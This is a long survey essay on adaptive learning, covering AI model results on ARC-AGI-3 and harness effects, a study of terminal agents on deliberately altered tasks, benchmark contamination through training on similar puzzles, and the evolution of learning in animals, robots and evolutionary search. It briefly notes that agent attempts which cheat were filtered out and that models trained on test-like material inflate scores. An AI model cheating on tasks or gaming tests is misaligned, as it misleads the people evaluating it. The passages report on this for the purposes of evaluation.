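ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings from the spring to find out what went wrong. The models often noticed what an action did without working out how to use it. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another applied paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. Models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. In another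 game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. That level was forgiving enough to win anyway, but the same mistake set the model back on the next level, and it never recovered.

Claude Opus 5 did much better in July. According to The Decoder, it solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people, and turned some tasks into algebra. The foundation attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning.

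ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results, including some with the model set to think for longer or shorter periods. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other harness. At a lower setting, called "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The harness made a large difference at both settings, but the headline figures are not quite comparable because they are the best scores for each harness, which came from different settings.

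With the standard harness, Astra's run cost about $26,000 at the maximum thinking setting and $48,000 at medium, where it scored only 38.6%. The maximum setting was cheaper because better thinking meant fewer moves, and so fewer calls to the model. Astra used actions more efficiently than most people, but it cost far more. Even the cheaper run came to about $475 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 a game.

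*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December, which cover commercial models and the annual competition. Programs in the competition have to run offline on limited hardware. The research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. In the ARC-AGI-2 part, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner.

### The model or its harness

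OpenAI investigated the July score because it seemed strange that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

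OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old history instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Its official score of 7.8% came from the semi-private games, which are harder.

The foundation replied, The Decoder reports, that a standard approach without any company's special settings was the fairest way to compare models. By September, however, it was publishing scores for both arrangements. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

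Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model, because the harness determines how much of its own history the model receives. Bennett's point that a program achieves nothing without the hardware that runs it applies here too. The standard harness mostly tests whether a model can write itself adequate notes, which is a narrower skill than learning a game. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, but few people would conclude that they couldn't reason.

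The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single score for each model, with 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2. Its figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapter score, so the figure for Fable 5.2 probably also comes from an adapter. If so, changing the harness reverses the order.

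Some harnesses do more than restore the model's memory. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one that let a model run code to search and transform the record of its past moves. They developed it on three public games, and the foundation then tried it on the other public ones. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score in another game stayed at 0.0%. The foundation concluded that success with such a harness on familiar games does not reliably carry over to new ones.

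Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a harness named Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema reached about 99% on the public games without any change to the models, using Claude Opus 4.8 first and Claude Fable 5 for a second attempt at any game where Opus scored below 80. But people had supplied the strategy of playing like a physicist, so by Chollet's standard they deserve part of the credit for that score.

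GPT-6 Astra's adapter passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it but gave no advice about how to play. The model still described the games as sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them, much as Schema would have required. Its 99.9% score is therefore better evidence than Schema's similar score that the model itself can learn new games. The 99.9% score also came from games the public had not seen.

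### Seeing the grid or planning the moves

A model might fail at a game because it cannot plan or because it cannot make out what is on the screen. The models receive the games as text, with a number for the colour of each cell, so a wall that a person sees at a glance is scattered among 4,096 numbers. Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that perception is the main obstacle.

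Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of a maze-like game in several forms. Given only numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and did not finish. With a picture of the same grid, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a description of the layout as well, it needed 12. When it could also write programs to search for a route, it needed 6, fewer than the human baseline of about 10. This was one trial on one level, but the difference between 6 actions and more than 200 is too large to dismiss as chance.

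A further experiment supports the argument less strongly. On a harder level, the model failed with pictures alone but finished in 6 actions after reading a briefing on the rules and what each object did. This shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules. However, a player is supposed to discover the rules, so the briefing removed the need for learning as well as any difficulty in seeing.

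On 23 games not used to develop it, Banwait's own software reconstructed the layout of the grid perfectly, but when it guessed from a single picture what the objects were for, it was right only 6% to 50% of the time. An agent that sees the grid perfectly still has to act to find out which shape it controls and what the goal is.

The other evidence is mixed. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by improving its memory, while the model still received the games only as text. The foundation argues that perception cannot be the limit, because with the right harness Opus 4.6 solved a game that it had failed in the same format. But that harness let the model process the grids with code, which may have helped it perceive them.

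Perception probably matters more for weaker models. Banwait's system, which runs the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on one processor, scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, up from 0.27 or less for an early version. Other parts of the system had changed too, so better perception may not explain all of the gain. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that uses the same model, also on one processor, and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests its ideas a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices.

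### Changing one thing in a familiar task

ARC-AGI-3 removes nearly everything a model might recognise. Surprises in practice are usually smaller, as when a familiar program has moved or no longer works as usual. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) studies changes of this sort with terminal agents, which are language models that work by typing commands into a computer.

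Suppose an agent must produce a file and usually saves it in a particular folder. The researchers make that folder read-only without telling the agent. The usual method no longer works, but the task is still possible because the agent can restore its write permission. Ashby did something similar when he reversed a connection in the homeostat.

An automated procedure based on GPT-5.5 creates the changes:

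1. It attempts an ordinary task several times and lists the assumptions on which its successful attempts relied.
2. It alters the computer so that one assumption is false, and leaves the instructions and the marking as they were.
3. It keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails and a revised one succeeds.
4. It attempts the altered task itself, and keeps the task only if it succeeds at least once by adapting and no attempt cheats.

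Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections. The figures are the percentages of tasks each model solved in one attempt, before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
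| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

In every collection, every model did worse on the altered tasks. A model's performance on the original tasks imperfectly predicted how well it handled the altered ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but twelve points lower on the altered ones.

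The size of the fall can mislead, because the score of a model that solves few tasks cannot fall far. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 fell by 14.3 points and Kimi-2.6 by 12.4, but Mistral lost about two-thirds of its successes and Kimi about a sixth. The selection of tasks also affects the results. The procedure discards changes that leave the original solution working, so the table does not show how often an ordinary software update would make an agent fail. It also discards tasks that GPT-5.5 could not solve, which probably favors GPT-5.5.

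The researchers then told the agents what had changed, without saying what to do about it. They measured how much of the lost success came back:

```
share recovered = (success when told − success when not told) / (original success − success when not told)
```

If an agent's success rate fell from 90% to 60% after a change and rose to 80% once it was told about the change, telling it would have recovered two-thirds of the loss. Singh and colleagues report that telling the agents recovered a substantial fraction of the loss across models. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in identifying the change.

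The agents often saw evidence of the change but failed to work out what it meant, much as models in the spring results on ARC-AGI-3 saw what a key did but drew no useful conclusion from it. Agents that adapted well used the evidence to diagnose the problem and revise their approach. The weaker ones tended to repeat what had already failed and then give up. Letting models reason for longer often helped, though not all of them benefited consistently.

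GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring, yet it solved between 72% and 80% of the altered computing tasks. The terminal study did not penalise extra actions, which explains some of the contrast, but prior knowledge probably explains more. A read-only folder may be unexpected in the middle of a task, but it is familiar to a model trained on a vast amount of text about computers. It changes the agent's situation without introducing unknown rules.

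### When developers know what kind of test to expect

Once a test is public, developers can prepare for tests of its kind even if they never see the actual questions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anybody intended it. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, the hidden ones contain little that is new to the model.

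ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, and the foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think only the numbers, without mentioning the test or the colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless included the correct ARC colours for two of the numbers, green for 3 and magenta for 6. Its training data had evidently included a good deal of ARC material. This does not prove that the model had memorised any answers, but it does mean that the type of puzzle was no longer new to it. OpenAI disclosed similar preparation in 2024. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before it scored 75.7%, but he still called its ability to adapt to new tasks unprecedented among GPT models.

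ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because only 25 games are public, and the private ones are more difficult and mostly work differently. But all the games are played on a grid, advance only when the player acts, begin with an easy level and leave the player to work out the goal. A developer who knows this can generate any number of games with the same features and train a model to explore them efficiently. Only the details of the private games are then unforeseen, and the score does not show whether an agent has practised on similar games.

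GPT-6 Astra's result is still impressive. It learned the rules of dozens of games that nobody had shown it, usually in fewer actions than people needed. Practice on other games could not have taught it those rules, but it is unclear how much practice contributed to its method of exploring. Evidence from outside the test would help settle this. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the training data probably included a lot about the original.

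Singh and colleagues trained agents to handle surprises, using 4,000 pairs of original and altered tasks. They also had agents state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Both methods improved results on altered tasks that the agents had not seen and on another collection of tasks. Ordinary training had also improved performance but left a significant gap between original and altered tasks. The new methods help anyone who needs a reliable agent, but they also mean that developers have now planned for broken assumptions about software, though not for the particular assumption that a tester breaks.

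One proposal, dating back to Chollet's 2019 paper, is to keep testing agents with newly invented games. The foundation now adds that private tests must differ in kind from any public examples. Testers could check this with the foundation's comparison of solution programs, by asking how much a program that solves the public games shortens the solution to a new one. Inventing such games is slow. The foundation tried out 414 candidates with 486 people to arrive at its 135 games, and its designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to build one. According to Faisal, the next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will set tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

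## When evolution produces learners instead of fixed behaviour

A developer who knows what kind of test to expect can prepare an agent for it, but natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future usefulness, because it works only through the survival and reproduction of existing individuals. Even so, selection has produced animals that can learn things their ancestors never needed to know. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, gives the example of birds that quickly learn to press a lever for food, although there are no levers in the wild.

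This is possible because selection can prepare a lineage for changes that recur. Suppose an insect has two food plants, and which of them is poisonous changes every few generations. Each change kills many of the insects that always eat the same plant, but fewer of those that taste both and remember which made them ill. The survivors don't inherit information about which plant will be poisonous next, but they do inherit a way of finding out, which will work again if the next change resembles the earlier ones. A lineage can cope with a completely new kind of change only by using abilities that spread for other reasons, as the bird does with the lever.

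### Wet years and dry years

Learning takes time that an animal could spend feeding or breeding, so it spreads only if its benefit outweighs the lost time. For example, an insect species might live for a year in a place where wet and dry years are equally common. A specialist would thrive in wet years, and a fixed generalist would do moderately well in any year. A learner would spend part of its life finding out what kind of year it is and then behave accordingly.

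| Type | Offspring in a wet year | Offspring in a dry year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 4 | 0.25 | 2.125 | 1 |
| Fixed generalist | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Learner | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The specialist has the highest ordinary average, but its numbers do not grow. A hundred specialists become 400 after a wet year and 100 again after a dry one. Because reproduction multiplies, long-term growth depends on the geometric mean:

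```
G = l₁^p₁ · l₂^p₂
```

Here l₁ and l₂ are the numbers of offspring per parent in the two kinds of year, and p₁ and p₂ are how often each kind occurs. For the specialist, G is the square root of 4 × 0.25, which is 1. After five wet and five dry years, 100 specialists are still 100, 100 generalists have become about 5,800, and 100 learners have become about 102,000.

If every year is wet, the specialist leaves four offspring to the learner's two, so if they start in equal numbers, it outnumbers the learner by about a thousand to one after ten years. In a dry year, however, the learner leaves eight times as many offspring as the specialist, which cancels out three wet years. The specialist therefore outnumbers the learner in the long run only if more than three-quarters of years are wet.

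Variation alone does not guarantee that learning will spread, even when wet and dry years are equally common. Suppose a parent's offspring are always half wet-year specialists and half dry-year specialists, and the dry-year type leaves 0.25 offspring in a wet year and 4 in a dry one. The lineage multiplies by 2.125 every year, wet or dry, and slightly outgrows the learner. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Some plants do something similar, without any individual learning, by producing seeds that do not all germinate in the same year.

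The geometric mean also describes growth rather than the chance of survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals and counted how many survived for 100 generations. When they held the geometric mean at 0.95 and made growth more variable, more populations survived. This is probably because a population shrinking by 5% a generation needs a run of good years to last that long, and more variable growth makes such a run more likely. They conclude that the best strategy for survival probably depends on the time span considered.

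### When experience is worth having

The learner in the example does well because conditions early in the year predict the rest of the year. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens generalised this by distinguishing change within a life from change between generations. Evolution favours learning when the past predicts the future within a life but not across generations. If conditions stay the same across generations, an inherited response does as well without the drawbacks of learning. *On the Evolution of Learning* points out that there is nothing to learn if conditions are unpredictable within a life.

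*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) tests similar ideas in a simulation. Each of 1,000 simulated animals inherits a small neural network that uses a cue, such as colour, to predict how nourishing a food item is. During its 500-step life, the animal first samples food to improve its predictions, then chooses the most promising of five items at each step. Animals that gather more energy have more offspring. The colour that marks the best food changes every generation, every ten generations or every hundred.

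After each sample, the network adjusts the last set of connections by a simple rule:

```
change in connection = learning rate × (actual quality − predicted quality) × activity
```

With a learning rate of 0.5, an animal that predicts a quality of 0.2 and finds 0.8 strengthens a fully active connection by 0.3. Offspring inherit the connections their parent was born with, not the ones it learned. They also inherit its learning rate and the length of its sampling period, with occasional mutations.

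In Kozielska and Weissing's simulation, efficient learning evolved readily, but was less likely to evolve when the environment seldom changed or lives were short. Where learning evolved, the frequency of change had surprisingly little effect on how long the animals sampled or how strongly they adjusted. Lifespan mattered more, as shorter-lived animals took fewer samples and learned more from each. The simulation supports Stephens's reasoning about when learning is advantageous, but it provides little evidence about how learning first arises, because the researchers supplied the learning rule and evolution only tuned it.

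A cue that is usually right can still do harm if everyone who follows it is wrong at the same time. The biologist Draghi showed in 2023 that such shared mistakes can prevent flexible responses from evolving. Suppose, in the earlier example, that spring rain predicts the type of year correctly 60% of the time. An insect that follows this cue leaves 4 offspring when the cue is right and 0.25 when it is wrong. If every insect sees the same rain, the geometric mean number of offspring is 4^0.6 × 0.25^0.4, or about 1.3, which is worse than the generalist's 1.5. If each insect had its own independent cue, 60% of them would be right every year, and the lineage would multiply by 2.5 each year. Dispersal helps for a similar reason, because relatives that live in different places do not all make the same mistake in the same year.

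### Selecting flies for learning

Fruit flies can produce a new generation in two weeks, so biologists can watch learning evolve in them. Kawecki and Frederic Mery gave female flies a choice between orange and pineapple jelly to lay their eggs on. One contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies can taste but not smell. Three hours later the researchers gave the flies fresh jelly of both flavours without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They switched the good flavour from one generation to the next. This meets Stephens's condition, because a fly could rely on the bitter taste as a guide during its own life but not on the flavour that had been good for the previous generation.

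The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but all the selected populations showed learning within two dozen generations. Unselected flies could reach similar scores with enough training, so selection had improved an existing ability. The selected flies learned faster and still avoided the bitter flavour after a three-hour delay, whereas unselected flies had lost most of their preference after one hour.

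Selecting for learning in this way does not show when learning would fail to evolve. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, adapted the procedure to find out. They varied two things:

- **Reliability of experience:** how often the flavour without quinine in the first phase was also the flavour from which they took the next generation's eggs.
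- **Fixity of the best action:** how often the same flavour was the right choice from one generation to the next.

A simplified calculation shows why both matter. Suppose orange is the right choice in 60% of generations (fixity) and experience is a correct guide 90% of the time (reliability). A fly that follows its experience will then be right more often than one that always chooses orange. If the two figures were reversed, the fly with the fixed preference would do better. If learning doesn't itself reduce fitness, it should evolve when reliability is higher than fixity. If it does, reliability has to exceed fixity by enough to make up for that loss.

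After 30 generations, the results agreed with this reasoning. Flies evolved better learning where experience was reliable and the best flavour kept changing, and selection worked against learning where experience was a poor guide and the best flavour seldom changed. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports that the outcome depended on the combination of how reliable experience was and how fixed the best flavour was. Environmental change therefore favours learning when it alters which flavour is best, but not when it alters what experience indicates.

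These experiments do not settle how general the evolved ability is. Kawecki reports that the flies selected with quinine were also better at avoiding a smell that had accompanied violent shaking. This involved a different behaviour and punishment, so selection had evidently improved more than their knowledge of fruit, although they still had to learn about a smell. In Dunlap-Lehtilä's second experiment, smells were reliable signals for some populations and colours for others. After 40 generations, each group learned better about the kind of signal that had been reliable for its ancestors. Selection can thus produce animals that learn some things more easily than others.

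The flies Kawecki selected for better learning lived shorter lives, and their larvae competed less well for food. In other experiments, flies selected to tolerate poor food as larvae or to age more slowly learned less well. These trade-offs may explain why wild flies have not evolved to learn as well as the ones Kawecki selected.

Direct tests of this kind are still rare. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) complain that models use "change" to mean quite different things. A more recent experiment on heat tolerance shows why these differences matter beyond learning. In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) kept flies for 11 generations at a steady 27 °C, in a regular daily cycle between 21 and 33 °C, or at the same temperatures in an order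 shuffled weekly. They then raised some descendants of each group in identical conditions to isolate inherited differences. Flies from the regular cycle had evolved better survival, while flies from the shuffled one laid fewer eggs, so unpredictable variation had not made the flies better all-round performers.

### Godfrey-Smith's thesis about the mind

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith extends this kind of reasoning from learning to the mind as a whole in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). He proposes that the function of mind is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. He uses "complexity" to mean heterogeneity, so an environment is complex if it can be in many different states. A trait's function, in his sense, is roughly the effect that explains why selection favoured it, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts.

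One of his examples is sea moss, a colony of tiny animals that has no mind. Some sea mosses grow spines when they detect chemicals from the sea slugs that eat them. Growing spines uses up resources, so a colony does best if it grows them only when slugs are around. Whether this flexibility is worth having depends on how common slugs are, how reliable the chemical signal is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Much the same factors decide whether learning will evolve in fruit flies. The thesis therefore doesn't imply that more complexity always produces more mind. An environment might vary in ways that don't affect the organism or that it can't detect.

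One objection is that organisms partly construct their environments, as the biologist Richard Lewontin argued. A beaver's dam keeps the water around its lodge deep through dry weather, and a burrow stays at a steadier temperature than the ground above. Godfrey-Smith, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, can answer that changing the environment is a way to deal with its complexity. The dam is useful because water levels would otherwise vary.

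That answer works less well when animals make their own surroundings more complex. An ape that lives among clever apes has to predict what they will do, and much of the difficulty comes from the other apes' intelligence. The complexity of the group therefore cannot fully explain the apes' intelligence, which helped to create it. It can still help explain why their intelligence increased further, but the explanation has to include how minds and environment affected each other.

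Another objection is that simple organisms also cope with complexity, so if that were enough to make something a mind, bacteria would have minds. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food by comparing the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds earlier. It also makes the enzymes for digesting lactose mainly when lactose is present and glucose, the sugar it prefers, is scarce.

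Godfrey-Smith doesn't claim that only minds can deal with complexity, and he expects no sharp line between cognition and simpler control processes. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative. Minds may be for coping with complexity, as wings are for flying, but that doesn't explain why one lineage evolved a large brain and another a tougher seed. Explaining that requires information about the drawbacks of each trait, lifespans and the reliability of experience, along with comparative data on brain size.

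### Evolved robots

With artificial evolution, researchers can choose the past environments exactly and then change them. Designers also don't have to program every response by hand. Funes, in *Discovery in AI*, considers such programming infeasible, partly because the environment will have changed by the time they finish.

Joseba Urzelai and Dario Floreano's *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* (2001) was an early comparison of evolved learning and evolved fixed behaviour. They used a small wheeled robot in an arena with a lamp at one end and a black patch at the other. Driving over the patch turned on the lamp. The robot earned fitness only for time spent under the lit lamp, so it had to visit the patch first, even though doing so earned no fitness.

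In one version, evolution set the strength of every connection in the robot's neural network, and the strengths stayed fixed during its life. In the other, each robot started life with random strengths, and evolution set the rules for changing them. The rules were variants of the psychologist Donald Hebb's principle that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. The robots with evolved rules reached good solutions in fewer generations.

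Urzelai and Floreano then tested the networks in conditions that had not been present during evolution. They changed the colour of the walls, moved the lamp and the patch, and transferred networks from a simulation to a physical robot and to a larger type of robot. The networks with evolved rules coped much better than those with fixed connections. A fixed connection that suited white walls could be wrong for dark ones, whereas the rules built new connections from whatever signals the robot received.

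It is less clear whether the robots learned about their new surroundings the way a fly learns about quinine. The rules changed the connections in response to activity in the network, without any signal of success or failure, and the connections kept changing as the robot moved from one part of the task to the next. The experiment is good evidence that evolving a process of adjustment can produce more robust behaviour than evolving the final settings, but weaker evidence that the robots remembered anything useful.

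Researchers can now search for learning rules on a far larger scale. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) ran a population of agents in many simulated environments and used their combined experience to improve the learning rule they shared. The resulting rule beat every existing one on a standard set of Atari games, and beat several leading rules on tests not used in its discovery. Unlike evolution by random mutation, the search calculated which changes to the rule would help, but it still supports the idea behind the earlier robots that success in varied environments can shape a way of learning that works in others.

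Antoine Cully and colleagues used evolution differently in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015). The unforeseen condition was damage to their six-legged robot. Beforehand, an evolutionary algorithm ran for a long time in a simulation of the intact robot and collected about 13,000 gaits. It sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and kept the fastest it found for each pattern. The collection therefore held many different kinds of good gait, including some that hardly used a particular leg.

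The damaged robot then searched this stock as follows:

1. It tried the gait that it expected to be fastest, and measured how fast it actually went.
2. It revised its estimate for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones.
3. It repeated this with the next most promising gait, and stopped when a gait's measured speed was close to the best it could still expect from any other.

Suppose a front leg has broken and the first gait the robot tries, which relies on that leg, barely moves it. The estimates for other gaits that use the leg in the same way fall too, so the robot soon tries a quite different gait, without having to identify the broken leg. The robot recovered from five kinds of damage, including missing legs, usually in less than two minutes.

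Ashby's homeostat also searched a stock of settings when something went wrong, but its settings were random, and it could not use a failure to choose which to try next. Cully's robot had a stock of gaits that evolution had already improved, and a map of which ones resembled each other. This made the search much faster but required more preparation. The researchers had not planned for a particular broken leg, but by sorting gaits according to leg use they had prepared well for broken legs in general. The search fails if no gait in the stock suits the damage.

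Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, replaced the stock of gaits with a single neural network. They trained it by reward on a huge variety of computer-generated robots and gave it a much longer memory of recent events than earlier walking systems had. The network could then control legged and wheeled robots it had not been trained on, and adjust to added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases it fell over at first but did better in later attempts. Its connections stayed fixed after training, so it adapted only through what it held in memory. Training produced a fixed policy that behaves like a learner because the robot's body varied between simulated lives but mostly stayed the same within each.

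Changing conditions can also produce generalists that do not learn. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. A language model proposed the mutations, and each round had to produce a program that could beat the winners of all previous rounds. Over many rounds, the programs got better at beating human-written opponents they had never faced. A program carries nothing over from one battle to the next, so each improvement came from evolution. The programs resemble the fixed generalist in the weather example. Battles may be too short for a program to benefit from learning about its opponent, as with the short-lived animals in Kozielska and Weissing's simulation.

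### Evolution as an intelligent searcher

If evolution can produce solutions that its designers had not thought of, one might call it intelligent. In a blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation, the ability to steer the future towards preferred outcomes without using many resources. A reader, Adam Ierymenko, replied that biological evolution involves much more than blind mutation and selection. Sexual reproduction combines useful genes from different parents, and some organisms mutate more under stress. He wrote that evolution "learns how to learn as well", which makes it "a form of very alien intelligence".

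The biologists Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry gave a more precise version of this claim in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). Genes regulate one another through networks, and selection can change the strength of their connections. If selection repeatedly favours organisms in which two traits occur together, it tends to strengthen the connections that produce both. This is mathematically similar to Hebb's principle. Random mutations then become more likely to produce combinations that resemble past successes, including some combinations that are new. For example, if longer front legs have usually gone with longer back legs, a single mutation may come to lengthen all four.

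This is a good account of how evolution, which has no foresight, can prepare a lineage for environments that do not exactly repeat past ones. The lineage acquires a bias towards variants that fit the structure its past environments shared. As with any learner that generalises from experience, this bias helps in a new environment that has the same structure and may hinder in one that does not.

Evolutionary search also takes far fewer trials than blind search because it keeps each change that helps instead of drawing whole combinations at random, as the calculation about flatworms in barium showed. Software engineers rely on this in systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025. AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, tests the results and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers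 with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method. It did worse without the evolutionary part, and also with only a weaker language model. Its success is therefore evidence that selection helps, but a poor guide to evolution in nature, where no language model proposes the mutations.

The case for calling natural evolution intelligent is weak on efficiency. A fly can learn in three hours which flavour is bitter. A population of flies that could not learn would need many generations to evolve the right preference, and would have to start again when the flavours switched. Selection can also remove a bad trait only after producing an organism that has it. How badly evolution scores depends on what counts as a resource. The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky that dividing a system's achievements by its resources makes little sense, because there are many kinds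 of input and no obvious way to add them up. Still, it is hard to think of a reasonable way to count generations and deaths that would make evolution look efficient at this task.

It is also doubtful that evolution has a goal. If the goal is to keep lineages alive, evolution usually fails, since most species that ever lived are extinct. If the goal is to make organisms better at surviving and reproducing, some genes are exceptions, because they spread by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm or eggs even though they make the animal less healthy or less fertile. The principle that selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself does predict such cases, but it only describes the mechanism, without identifying a goal towards which the mechanism adjusts its behaviour.

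The comparison also has to distinguish the search process from what it produces. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed to an earlier post in which Yudkowsky places cats and butterflies at one level, and natural selection and sexual recombination at another. By that distinction, a clever cat is no evidence that selection is clever, just as a strong chess program is no evidence that the computer that trained it understands chess. Another reader objected that the levels overlap, because animals with brains choose their mates and so do some of the selecting. According to Kawecki's review, learning can speed up genetic change in some circumstances and slow it in others. For instance, if most flies learn to avoid a bad flavour, those born with a dislike of it have less of an advantage.

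Whether evolution counts as intelligent depends on the definition. Wang's definition excludes evolution because it treats intelligence as change within an individual. Legg and Hutter's could in principle give a lineage a score, if someone treated the lineage as an agent, its variants as actions and its growth as reward. The score would probably be low in environments that change quickly, because a lineage needs at least one generation, and usually many, to respond. In a sudden and entirely new situation, a population whose members cannot learn depends on some of them already happening to have a suitable trait.

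## Brains, flexibility and survival in new habitats

For centuries people have moved animals to places where none of their ancestors lived, either by accident or to hunt or farm them. Some of the new populations spread and others died out. Records of these introductions provide a rough test of whether flexible behaviour helps an animal in conditions that natural selection did not prepare it for. Many biologists expect that it does, and that species with larger brains are more flexible. They call this the brain size–environmental change hypothesis.

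### Mammals and birds released abroad

Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, counted each release of a species on an island, or in a mainland state, outside its native range as one introduction. An introduction succeeded if it led to a lasting population. They excluded releases that were less than 20 years old, had an uncertain outcome, or lacked a record of how many animals people had released. This left 513 introductions of 100 species. Brain weights were available for 66 of the species, which accounted for about 440 introductions, and roughly 77% of those succeeded.

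Large animals have large brains mainly because they are large. Brain weight in mammals rises roughly with body weight to the power of two-thirds, so a species eight times as heavy as another should have a brain about four times as heavy. What matters for the hypothesis is the departure from this expectation:

```
relative brain size = log(brain weight) − log(brain weight expected for the body weight)
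```

The relation between brain size and body size differs somewhat between orders such as rodents and carnivores, so in their main analysis Sol and colleagues compared each species with others of its own order. A second method, which used the mammals' family tree, gave similar results.

Relative brain size predicted success, but neither brain weight nor body weight did so alone. After allowing for the number of animals released and the range of habitats the species uses in its native range, the effect on the log odds of success was 1.94, with a standard error of 0.64. A brain twice the expected size would multiply the odds by about 1.8 if the brain measure uses base-10 logarithms, raising a 77% chance of success to 86%, or by 3.8 if it uses natural logarithms, raising that chance to 93%. The standard error is a third of the estimate, so the true effect could easily be half as large. The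 number of animals released also mattered a great deal, probably because one bad winter can wipe out a small group regardless of its members' intelligence.

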